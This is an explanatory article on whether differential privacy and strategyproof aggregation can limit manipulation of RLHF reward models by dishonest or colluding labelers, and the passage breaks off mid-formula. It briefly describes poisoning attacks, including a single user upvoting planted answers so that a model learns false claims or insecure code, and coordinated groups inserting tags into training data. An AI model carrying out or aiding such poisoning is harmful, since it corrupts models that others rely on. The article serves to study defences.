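# Can differential privacy protect reward learning from strategic, colluding or malicious labelers?

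## Preference labels, reward models and differential privacy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. A labeler, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary chatbot user, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these marks, called preference labels, and fit a reward model (a model that scores answers) to them. They then train a language model to write answers that score well, so a labeler who lies has some influence on how the finished model behaves.

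Differential privacy comes from the statistics of confidential records. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 as a limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Apple, Google and the US census have since adopted it (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024, *Differential Privacy*). Its purpose is to keep outsiders from working out what a person's record contained, but the same limit also restricts how much a person can change the result by falsifying their record. How well this protection carries over to reward learning depends a good deal on how many people are lying and on what counts as one person's data.

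### From labels to a trained model

The usual account of how a labeler chooses is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Suppose that answer a to prompt x has a hidden score r(x, a), its reward. The probability that a labeler prefers a to b is then

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

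Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them by maximum likelihood. They choose the reward model's parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible, by maximizing the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, work out what one label contributes when the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. The label moves the weights toward the winner's features and away from the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the current model gave the opposite result. False labels are often improbable under the model, so they often move the weights more than honest ones do. If the model gives an answer a 95% chance of winning, an honest label for it is scaled by 0.05 and a false label against it by 0.95, which is nineteen times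 as much.

Developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The best policy (the model's rule for choosing answers) multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(η·r(x, a)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The number η sets how strongly the reward changes these probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward through the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It then substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the rescaling factor cancels because both answers share it. Developers can minimize the resulting loss directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) showed in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that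 under linear assumptions RLHF and DPO both reduce to logistic regression on the same labels, so a false label enters both at the same point.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 labelers each make 50 comparisons between an answer in style A and one in style B. Of these labelers, 550 prefer A and 450 prefer B, and each always chooses their preferred style. A therefore receives 27,500 of the 50,000 labels, and maximum likelihood puts its reward ahead of B's by log(27,500/22,500), or about 0.20. Training amplifies this small lead. With η = 10, a model that initially used both styles equally often would end up writing in style A about seven times as often as in style B.

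If one supporter of A switches sides, the lead falls only from 0.201 to 0.197, even without differential privacy. But the labelers in this example are all voting on a single question, and real reward models have many features. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which a single labeler ruins the policy by overstating a preference about a feature that neither that labeler nor anyone else cares about.

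### Who might lie, and why

Kleine Buening and colleagues consider strategic labelers, who have their own reward functions and answer a fixed set of comparisons as if they held different preferences, because they prefer the resulting policy. Such a labeler might exaggerate a political leaning to offset labelers on the other side. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of learned voting and aggregation rules, treats this behavior as normal for anyone who understands how the developer combines the labels. Strategic labelers weigh gains against effort, so a developer might deter them by making the gain small.

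Labelers can also coordinate. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that control a share α of the training data and change it according to a plan. In its example, job applicants all insert the same formatting tag into their résumés so that a screening model learns to link the tag with a skill in demand. The paper focuses on the critical mass, which is the smallest share the group needs to reach the level of success it wants. Solanki and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to such groups, which may be workers or users with no other means of influence, but the mathematics doesn't depend on whether the group's cause is good.

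Some attackers want one specific result, such as a false statement that the model repeats to everybody, and may not care what else the training does. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single ordinary user can do this using only prompts and votes. The user prompts the model so that some of its randomly varying answers contain the planted claim, then upvotes those answers and downvotes the rest. After training on this feedback, the model had taken up invented facts and false financial news, and in another version of the attack it leaned toward insecure code. Theoretical work usually assumes a more powerful attacker. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, an adversary inspects the whole dataset and can then change up to a fraction α of the labels at will. The prospect of only a small gain does not deter such attackers, so a defense has to bound the damage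 they can do.

### The definition

Let M be a randomized computation, for instance the training of a reward model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. Very large values of ε put almost no limit on the change. In the example, suppose ε is 0.1 per labeler. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, if an outcome has a 20% chance when a given labeler is honest, it has at most a 22.1% chance whatever that labeler does instead.

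A simple voting rule illustrates the definition. Suppose the developer only needs to choose between styles A and B, and chooses each with probability proportional to exp(ε × votes/2). Each labeler has one vote. This is a case of the exponential mechanism, which Pai and Roth (2018) use to build auctions in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*. With 550 votes for A, 450 for B and ε = 0.1, the rule picks A about 99.3% of the time and B about 0.669% of the time. If one labeler switches from A to B, B's chance rises to 0.739%. The ratio of the two chances is 1.104, just under the limit of e^0.1 ≈ 1.105.

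Pai and Roth also give an equivalent definition that is useful for studying incentives. However non-negative values are assigned to outcomes, changing one unit of data multiplies the expected value by at most e^ε. These values can represent the labeler's own preferences, and the theorem that a labeler gains very little by lying follows almost directly.

Most private training of neural networks satisfies only a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small constant to the bound:

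Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Fioretto and colleagues describe δ as a margin of error and advise keeping it well below one over the number of records. This matters for manipulation because, with 1,000 labelers and δ = 1/1,000, a developer could pick one labeler at random, do whatever that person wants, and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0.

Definitions of differential privacy also vary in what it means for two datasets to differ in one record. Some compare datasets with and without a given record, while others compare datasets in which one record is replaced by another. A lie replaces a truthful record with a false one, which amounts to removing one record and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record gives only 2ε against a lie. In the 1,000-labeler example, ε = 0.1 refers to replacement.

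### Groups, and what happens after training

What if two labelers lie? Call the honest dataset D₀, the dataset with one lie D₁, and the dataset with both D₂. Each differs from the one before in a single labeler, so the definition applies twice:

Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · e^ε · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] = e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

Applying the privacy guarantee to k labelers one at a time shows that together they can change the probability of any output of M by at most a factor of e^(kε). This property, called group privacy, requires no further assumption about M or how the k labelers coordinate. At ε = 0.1, the factor is 1.22 for two labelers and 2.7 for a coalition of ten.

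The δ term grows as well. Every step adds a new δ and multiplies the existing ones by e^ε. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) note in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* that the total after k steps is therefore δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, that is about 1,400 times the original δ, so a value that looks negligible for one person may not be negligible for a group.

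The guarantee holds whatever developers do with the output M(D), provided they do not go back to the private data. This property is called post-processing. For a fixed procedure f, f(M(D)) lands in a given set exactly when M(D) lands among the inputs that f sends there, and the definition already covers every event about M(D). If f makes random choices of its own, the bound holds for each possible outcome of those choices and so holds on average.

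This is very convenient for RLHF, because a policy derived from a private reward model inherits the same ε and δ. Cho and Sun make only the reward model private, then derive the policy either through the exact formula or by sampling several answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score. The bound therefore applies to the policy's behavior as well as the reward model's parameters. For example, one labeler can change the probability that the deployed model repeats a particular false claim about a company by no more than the definition allows. DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer has to either protect the labels beforehand or make the training of the language model itself private.

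### Two ways of adding noise

Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965, before differential privacy existed, for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In the version that Fioretto and colleagues describe, a respondent flips a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the respondent flips again and answers yes or no according to the second flip. Someone with the embarrassing trait says yes with probability 3/4, and someone without it says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = log 3, or about 1.1.

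The standard method for preference labels is to keep the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flip it otherwise, as in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025). The ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε. At ε = 0.1, a label is kept only 52.5% of the time, so the developer needs a great many labels to recover the majority preference. High values of ε give little privacy because they leave almost every label unchanged. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) applied the method to survey questions in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* and calculated that, with four possible answers and ε = 9, it alters fewer than one label in 2,000. Their training set had 1,500 labels, so on average fewer than one was changed.

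Randomized response gives local differential privacy because it adds noise before the learner receives the label, so the labeler does not have to trust the developer. But if the coin flip happens on the labeler's own device, the developer has to trust the labeler to perform it. A dishonest labeler can skip it and send any label, and the e^ε bound then no longer applies to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyze corruption before and after the noise as separate settings, and corruption after the noise is harder to defend against.

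Central privacy leaves the labels intact and puts the noise into the training. The standard method is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary procedure that improves a model in many small steps. Zhao and colleagues set out each round as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the records, each with probability q.
2. Compute each record's gradient, the direction in which that record would move the parameters, and scale it down to length C if it is longer.
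3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Update the model with the noisy total.

Adding or removing one record changes the total in step 3 by at most C, and replacing one changes it by at most 2C. A labeler who contrives an example with a gradient of length 100 can therefore change the total no more than if the gradient had length C, and the noise obscures even that change. The privacy loss accumulates over the rounds. It depends on q, σ and the number of rounds but not on C, because the noise scales with C.

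The cap can distort training if it clips gradients often. Cho and Sun point out that this is a risk when developers apply DP-SGD to the policy, as in private DPO. The gradients then include a division by the probability of an answer, which may be close to zero, so they can be arbitrarily long. A reward model that fits only a final layer on top of fixed, bounded features has gradients of bounded length, so the developer can set C high enough that clipping rarely happens. This is one of their reasons for applying differential privacy to the reward model.

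### What counts as one unit

The guarantees described so far apply to one unit of data, and the choice of unit determines whether they are useful against a dishonest labeler. Early work on private reward learning, such as *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023), protects single preference labels. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) object that a labeler usually contributes many labels, and they define a version in which the unit is all of one person's labels.

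In the 1,000-labeler example, with ε = 0.1 per labeler, one person who falsifies all 50 of their labels can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1.105. If ε were 0.1 per label instead, the same person's labels would count as a group of 50 units, and the bound would be e^5, or about 148. That would allow an outcome's probability to rise from 0.5% to 74%. Both systems could accurately be described as having "ε = 0.1", but the second gives almost no protection.

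Extending randomized response from label-level to labeler-level privacy requires much more noise. Zhang and colleagues note that each of a labeler's m labels must be randomized at ε/m. For 50 labels and a total ε of 0.1, that is 0.002 per label, so each label stays unchanged with probability 50.05%. DP-SGD offers a better method. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that samples people instead of records, averages the gradients from each person's records, and clips the average. Fifty false labels from one labeler are then subject to the same cap as a single false label. A per-record guarantee, by contrast, constrains the people with the most data least, and contributions can be very uneven. In the paper's collection of emails from the company Enron, the median sender had 2 messages in the training set and the most prolific had 5,049.

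Labeler-level privacy still has gaps. The label-only versions assume that the prompts and answers stay the same when the labels change. That is reasonable for a paid worker who receives a fixed batch, but the attacker of Hillel and colleagues also writes the prompts. Cho and Sun protect the whole record of prompt, answers and label, which suits data from chatbot users better, but their guarantee covers one record, not one person. Developers can only clip by account, so someone who runs 50 fake accounts counts as 50 labelers in training, and the bound on their influence is back to e^5.

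## Theorems on incentives: when small influence makes lying unprofitable

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules, such as auctions and voting systems, that give self-interested people a reason to report honestly. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) pointed out that a differentially private rule partly achieves this without further design, because a person whose report can barely change the outcome can gain very little by falsifying it. The argument needs only a few lines of algebra and no assumptions about what people want. It also applies to labelers, as long as ε covers everything that one labeler contributes.

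### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a participant's satisfaction with each outcome is a number between 0 and 1, called their utility. Let H be their expected utility if they report honestly and L their expected utility if they lie, while everyone else's reports stay the same. Changing one person's data multiplies the expected value of any non-negative quantity by at most e^ε, so

L ≤ e^ε · H.

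Subtracting H from both sides gives the most that a lie can gain:

L − H ≤ (e^ε − 1) · H ≤ e^ε − 1.

The last step holds because H is at most 1. When ε is at most 1, e^ε − 1 is at most 2ε, and Pai and Roth state the theorem with this 2ε bound. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) tightens the bound by rearranging the same inequality as H ≥ e^(−ε) · L. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε, the gain from lying is at most ε. At ε = 0.1, that is at most a tenth of the difference between the best possible outcome and the worst.

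The gain is often much smaller than that, because the bound is proportional to H. In the 1,000-labeler vote between styles A and B, for example, B has a 0.669% chance of winning at ε = 0.1. A labeler who cares only about B winning has an expected utility of 0.00669, and lying can raise it by at most about 0.0007.

The proof requires utilities that are never negative. For utilities between −1 and 1, Nissim and Xiao's *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* derives a bound of 2(e^ε − 1). Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which is all that DP-SGD provides, the bound for utilities between 0 and 1 becomes e^ε − 1 + δ. The utility must also come from the private output or from something the developer derives from it, such as the finished model's behavior. The bound therefore doesn't cover wages, bribes or the effort of reading two long answers.

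Approximate guarantees of honesty are attractive partly because exact ones are hard to get. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) starts from a classic theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite. When people may hold any preferences over three or more outcomes, the only non-trivial strategyproof rules without randomness let a single person decide. Economists can avoid this by charging participants money or by restricting the preferences they may have. A differentially private rule needs neither, because it allows a small possible gain from lying.

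### Coalitions

By group privacy, the same bound holds for k labelers who coordinate, with kε in place of ε. Each of them gains at most e^(kε) − 1, which is at most 2kε when kε ≤ 1. Paying one another doesn't help them. In lecture slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper, Avigad (2008) notes that the inequality applies equally to the sum of the members' utilities, and payments within the group leave that sum unchanged.

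Pai and Roth state the bound for k much smaller than 1/ε, and it weakens quickly as k grows. At ε = 0.1, it is 0.35 for a coalition of three and 1.01 for a coalition of seven. The second figure exceeds the full range of utility, so it rules out no possible gain. The tighter version, 1 − e^(−kε), still allows each of the seven labelers to gain up to 0.50.

This guarantee is weak, but exact strategyproofness alone gives no guarantee against coalitions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and no bidder acting alone can gain by lying. But suppose three bidders value a painting at $100, $90 and $20. If the second bidder stays out, the first pays $20 instead of $90, and the two can split the $70 saved. Some strategyproof rules also resist groups. In a simple majority vote between two styles, for example, the supporters of B can do no better than to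 vote for B. But that resistance depends on the particular rule, while the 2kε bound holds for every differentially private rule.

Combining strategyproof rules can also create an incentive to lie that none of them creates alone, for example when a developer trains two models on the same labels and uses both results. Differential privacy still limits the gain from lying, because the privacy parameters add up. Pai and Roth show that two ε-private computations together are 2ε-private, so a lie gains at most 4ε from the pair.

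### The exponential mechanism and its accuracy

A rule that ignored its participants would also give them no reason to lie, so a useful theorem has to promise a good outcome as well. McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism does this for any choice from a list R of possible outcomes. The developer gives each outcome r a score q(r), computed from the reports, and picks r with probability proportional to

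exp(ε · q(r) / (2Δ)),

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person's report can change any score. If one person changes their report, the expression for a given outcome changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum over all outcomes, by which the developer divides to get probabilities, also changes by at most e^(ε/2). Together that makes e^ε, so the rule is ε-differentially private.

The accuracy theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − β, the chosen outcome scores within

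(2Δ/ε) · ln(|R|/β)

of the best one, where |R| is the number of outcomes. Roth proves it by comparing weights. An outcome whose score falls short of the best by t has at most exp(−εt/(2Δ)) times the best outcome's probability. There are at most |R| such outcomes, so the chance of choosing any of them is at most |R| · exp(−εt/(2Δ)). Setting this equal to β and solving for t gives the formula.

In the vote between two styles, one labeler changes a total by at most one vote, so Δ = 1. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the margin is 20 · ln 40, or about 74 votes, so the rule picks a style within 74 votes of the best with 95% probability. Since A leads by 100 votes, the theorem guarantees that A wins at least 95% of the time. The exact probability is 99.3%. The margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so choosing among 1,000 candidate models instead of two would widen it to about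 198 votes.

The margin is a fixed number of votes, however many people take part, so limiting each labeler's influence affects the result less in a larger group. To keep 2kε at or below 0.1 for coalitions of ten, the developer would need ε = 0.005, which raises the margin to 1,476 votes, more than there are labelers. The rule would then pick A only 56% of the time. With 100,000 labelers split in the same proportions, A would lead by 10,000 votes, and the same margin would hardly matter.

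McSherry and Talwar's example was a seller of digital goods, who can make unlimited copies and wants the single price that brings in the most money. The exponential mechanism comes within about (log n)/ε of the best revenue from n buyers. Roth compares this with the best exactly strategyproof auction then known, which could fall short by about √n. Giving up exact strategyproofness greatly reduces the lost revenue, provided that buyers who could gain very little by lying still report honestly.

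### If lying barely pays, neither does honesty

The main objection, from Nissim and colleagues, is to that proviso. The proof also holds with H and L exchanged, so an honest report can improve on a false one by at most e^ε − 1. Every report, including the honest one, is therefore nearly optimal, and the theorem gives no positive reason to report honestly.

In the example, a supporter of A who votes for B raises B's chance of winning by only 0.07 percentage points. If A's victory is worth $100 to a labeler, an honest vote is worth about seven cents. A ten-cent bribe outweighs that, as does a grudge against the developer or the wish to finish a batch early.

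Very small incentives need not favor lying. Leung and Lui (2012) argue in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* that telling the truth is simple, while working out a profitable lie takes effort and may trouble the conscience. Their argument seems reasonable for someone reporting a home address. It is less convincing for a labeler, because an honest label requires reading and comparing two answers, while clicking at random does not.

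Nissim and colleagues also show that small gains can give everyone a reason to make the same report. In their example, a seller must set a price of 0.5 or 1, and each buyer values the product slightly above one of those two figures. Buyers see the price before they decide whether to buy, so their reports affect only the price. Reporting the lower value always makes the lower price slightly more likely, so it is every buyer's best report, whatever the others do. If all the buyers value the product above 1 but report the lower value, the seller almost certainly charges 0.5 and earns half of what was possible. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits what each buyer can gain by lying but not the combined damage when many buyers lie.

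Adding noise can make a strategyproof rule manipulable. Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, considers people who each want a facility as close as possible to their own point on a line. For labelers, the line could be a scale of answer length from 0 to 1. Choosing the median report, which minimizes the total distance to all reports, is strategyproof: someone who wants longer answers than the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. The exponential mechanism, which picks a point at random but favors those with a smaller total distance, is not strategyproof for any ε above zero. For example, when ε is small, a single participant who wants a length of 0.25 does better to claim 0, because the more extreme report shifts more probability away from the long end of the scale.

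### Removing the gain altogether

Several authors have built rules that are both private and exactly strategyproof, which is easy for a choice between two candidates. Chen, Chong and colleagues (2012), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy*, and Nissim and Xiao describe an election that adds random noise to the difference between the vote totals and then declares the winner. For any fixed value of the noise, this is a majority vote in which one candidate has a head start, so it is still best to vote honestly.

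The election also accounts for voters who dislike revealing their opinions, as labelers might when they judge answers about politics. Xiao observed that this dislike can outweigh the tiny benefit of honesty, even under a rule that is both private and strategyproof. Chen and colleagues reply by considering each value of the noise separately. If a vote does not change the winner, a false vote protects nothing, because the public result is the same either way. If it does change the winner, an honest voter gains the full value of the preferred candidate, and a small enough ε keeps the privacy harm below that value. This works because the benefit of honesty and the privacy harm become unlikely together, whereas a bribe for a false vote does not shrink in the same way.

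The election builds on earlier work by Xiao, who gives a general method for making strategyproof rules private. The method counts how many participants gave each possible report, adds noise to the counts and applies the original rule to the noisy counts, as if extra anonymous people had taken part. The noise must not make any count negative, and rounding negative counts up to zero breaks the guarantee. The error grows with the number of possible reports, so the method suits short multiple-choice questionnaires. It is impractical for most preference datasets, because a labeler who makes 50 different comparisons can submit any of 2^50 patterns, about a million billion. The developer would also need to start with an exactly strategyproof rule.

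Payments offer a more general route. Huang and Kannan (2012), in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, let the score of each outcome be the total value that participants say they place on it. They use a fact from statistical physics: among all ways of assigning probabilities to the outcomes, the exponential mechanism picks the one that maximizes

(expected total value) + (2/ε) · (entropy),

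where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Each participant then pays for the loss they cause to the rest of this sum, meaning the entropy term and the value to everyone else. After the payment, a participant's utility equals the whole sum minus an amount that their own report cannot affect. The mechanism maximizes the true sum only if they report their true values, so honesty is exactly optimal.

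The charges can be tiny. If every labeler in the vote between A and B values their preferred style at $100, a supporter of A pays less than two cents. These payments make lying unprofitable, but labelers are still nearly indifferent between voting honestly and lying, because an honest vote is worth only about seven cents more to them than a false one.

They also require knowing how much money each possible trained model would be worth to each labeler, whereas a preference label records only which of two answers is better. Huang and Kannan have no efficient way to compute the probabilities and prices in general, and they assume that participants care only about average gains and losses. A developer could deduct small charges from a paid worker's wages, but the rest of the scheme looks hard to apply to reward learning.

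### Giving honesty a reward of its own

Other replies make something participants care about depend directly on their own reports. In the digital-goods auction, Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding: a buyer gets the product, and pays for it, exactly when their stated value is at least the chosen price. Lying can then cause a large loss, because overstating can force a buyer to pay more than the product is worth to them, and understating can leave them without it. Roth proves that honesty remains within ε of the best strategy if, at every price, an honest report gives the buyer the best purchase decision.

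In the example with prices 0.5 and 1, suppose the product is worth 1.2 to each of 1,000 buyers and ε is 0.1. If the other buyers are honest, the price is almost certainly 1, and a buyer who understates their value misses a benefit of 0.2. But if everyone else understates, the price is almost certainly 0.5, and a buyer loses nothing by joining them. Binding reports therefore discourage lying best when most people are already honest.

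Chen and colleagues mention a version closer to labeling, a poll on which of two magazines is more popular, where each respondent receives a copy of the magazine they chose. A chatbot developer could similarly train the shared model on everyone's labels and also use each user's labels to personalize that user's answers. Users who lied would then get worse answers.

Nissim and colleagues need such a link only occasionally. They run the exponential mechanism with probability 1 − q. With probability q, they ignore the reports when choosing an outcome, then restrict each participant to the action that would be best for them if their report were true. In one example, a government can afford two of three retraining programs and usually favors the pair with the highest total value. Sometimes it instead picks a pair at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two they claimed to prefer,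 so someone who submits a false ranking can end up in the program they like less.

Honesty becomes the best strategy once the expected penalty is at least as large as the most a lie could gain:

q · p · γ ≥ 2ε.

Here γ is the smallest loss a lie causes when the random choice exposes it, and p is the probability of such a choice. This penalty does not shrink as more people take part. If the developer instead let one randomly chosen participant decide everything, honest reports would also be best, but a participant's lie would affect the outcome with probability only 1/n.

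Privacy and holding buyers to their reports are both necessary. Nissim and colleagues give an example in which a single buyer's report can move the price from nearly zero to 1. A buyer can then gain so much from lying that being held to the report is not a deterrent. Privacy must make the gain small enough for a modest penalty to exceed it.

The second procedure could give each chatbot user a personal model in the style they voted for. If the right style is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the condition requires q = 0.2 when ε = 0.1. To a user who values the right style at $100, an honest vote would then be worth about $20 instead of seven cents, enough to outweigh most bribes. However, the developer would have to discard the collective choice one time in five. The procedure also reduces privacy somewhat, since the model a user receives reveals how they voted.

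The penalty for lying is much weaker when preferences can differ by small amounts. Nissim and Xiao work through an auction with prices from one cent to a dollar, in which a buyer who misstates their value by a cent loses half a cent with a probability of 1%. If the second procedure runs 5% of the time, ε has to be below 0.00000125. At that level the accuracy formula allows a shortfall of about $12 million, so the guarantee is useful only with tens of millions of buyers.

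Binding reports and the lottery both depend on labelers who will use the model and care how well it serves them. This is plausible for ordinary users, but paid workers may never see the finished model. An attacker who wants the model to repeat a false claim to other people can vote from a spare account and ignore the answers that account receives.

Leung and Lui offer a more practical tool for paid workers, in which the organizer checks m of the n participants at random and fines anyone caught lying an amount d. The expected fine for a liar is (m/n) · d, so honesty is the best strategy if this is at least as much as anyone can gain by lying. To deter a coalition of r people who share their gains, the expected fine must be r times as large. Suppose a labeler has $100 at stake in the outcome and ε is 0.1, so that they can gain at most $10 by lying. Checking 5% of labelers would then require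 a fine of $200. Without privacy, a labeler might gain the full $100 by lying, and the fine would have to be $2,000, which few employers could collect.

The method only works where the truth can be checked, which is why Leung and Lui exclude political elections. A developer can check which of two programs runs or which answer gives the right date. But many preference labels record taste, such as a preference for warm answers over terse ones, and a labeler who lies about taste is unlikely to be fined.

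## Theorems on strategic labelers in reward learning

Kleine Buening and colleagues try to discourage lying by changing how the developer combines labels, without using payments or fines. They prove that requiring exact strategyproofness can make the learned policy much worse, and that taking a median over labelers is approximately strategyproof under some strong assumptions.

### How one labeler can ruin the policy

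In the model, every answer has a vector φ of d known features, such as its length or warmth, and labeler i has a vector θᵢ of weights on those features. Labeler i's reward for an answer is the weighted sum θᵢ · φ. A labeler's utility from a policy is their average reward for its answers, and welfare is the average utility of all k labelers, whether or not they belong to a coalition. Each labeler judges n fixed pairs of answers. Honest labelers choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their true weights, while strategic ones pick one set of false weights and answer every comparison as if those were their true weights. The theorems therefore don't cover someone who answers most comparisons honestly and flips a chosen few.

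The first target is Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each labeler's weights separately, then looks for the policy with the highest total reward under cautious estimates. Suppose two labelers have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model can give answer a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer b, with features (3/4, 0). Answer a has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler claims weights of (1, −1), the apparent total for a drops to 0.5, below b's 0.75, so the developer picks b. This raises the first labeler's own reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

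A labeler who lies can cost the others far more reward than the lie gains them. In one instance of the paper's main example, ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about humor. Answer a scores 0.9999 for accuracy and zero for everything else. Answer b scores zero for accuracy, 0.01 for humor and 0.99995 for bullet points, which nobody cares about. With honest labels, a wins with a total reward of 9.999. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care about bullet points instead, with a weight of 10, b's apparent total is 9.9995 and b wins. The true total falls to 0.01, all of which goes to the eleventh labeler.

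The lie works because the method accepts a weight ten times as large as any honest labeler's. A developer who capped every weight at 1 would still have chosen a over b. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 per labeler would also have limited the lie, because no report from the eleventh labeler could multiply b's probability by more than 1.105. With so few labelers, however, the noise is also harmful, because the exponential mechanism would pick b about 38% of the time even if everyone were honest.

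### What exact strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues then show that, with k labelers, any exactly strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, however many labels it collects. With 1,000 labelers, that limit is 0.1%.

The proof turns an election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes an answer with its own feature, and each voter becomes a labeler. A labeler's reward is 1 for their favorite answer, slightly less than 1 for their second choice, and close to zero for the rest, in order of preference. Linear rewards can express every ranking this way, so a strategyproof learning method would give a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that such a rule, if it uses no randomness, either lets one voter decide the winner or has at most two possible winners.

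Both kinds of rule can do very badly. Suppose one labeler decides, and ranks answer 1 first and answer 2 second, while everybody else ranks answer 2 first and answer 1 last. The rule picks answer 1, for a total reward of 1, although answer 2 would give almost k. If only two answers can win, all labelers may rank both near the bottom, which makes welfare close to zero.

Randomness doesn't help. Gibbard proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof rule with randomness is a lottery over these two kinds of rules, those that let one labeler decide alone and those restricted to two answers. The paper's proof gives every labeler a different favorite but the same second choice, which is worth almost 1 to everybody. A labeler who decides alone picks their own favorite, which is worth almost nothing to the others. A rule restricted to two answers probably leaves out the shared second choice, because the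 proof includes many other answers that could have filled that role. The total reward is again about 1 out of a possible k.

The result applies only when there are at least three competing answers. When labelers choose between styles A and B, majority vote is strategyproof and gives most of them what they want.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To get around the impossibility, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what policies can do. The average features that policies can produce must fill a box, meaning the developer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The bullet-point example violates this assumption because the model can only use more bullet points by giving up accuracy. Real features often conflict too, such as brevity and thoroughness, which are hard to combine in one answer.

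Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler is reporting. Its radius shrinks roughly as √(d/n).
3. Pick one point from each region and take the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of candidate medians.
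4. Score each policy by its average reward under the candidate that is least favorable to it.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Suppose first that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. In a box, the best policy pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative, so the size of a weight hardly matters. If five labelers give length the weights −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3, the median is 0.5 and the model writes long answers. If the second labeler claimed −100 instead, the median would still be 0.5, whereas the average would fall from 0.3 to −19.5. Claiming a positive weight could only favor the long answers this labeler dislikes, so honesty is exactly optimal.

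With limited data, an estimation error can put a weak preference on the wrong side of zero, and a labeler can guard against this by exaggerating. The possible gain from lying is then, with probability at least 1 − β, no more than

constant · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/β))/n).

The coefficient κᵢ measures how poorly labeler i's comparisons cover the features of every policy the developer might end up with. It is large if, for instance, the labeler rarely sees two answers that differ in warmth. Labelers who receive fixed pairs can't change κᵢ, but users who write their own prompts might be able to.

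The bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. Its constant includes a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and is about 22 for rewards between −3 and 3. With ten features, each labeler would have to judge more than 13,000 pairs to reduce the possible gain to a tenth of that range, even if κᵢ and the remaining constants were 1. But the lies that still benefit a labeler are fairly harmless. A labeler's best strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, and the paper proves the same welfare bound for labelers who follow such strategies as for honest ones.

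That welfare bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, is a shortfall of at most

√(d/k) + k · κ* · √(d/n),

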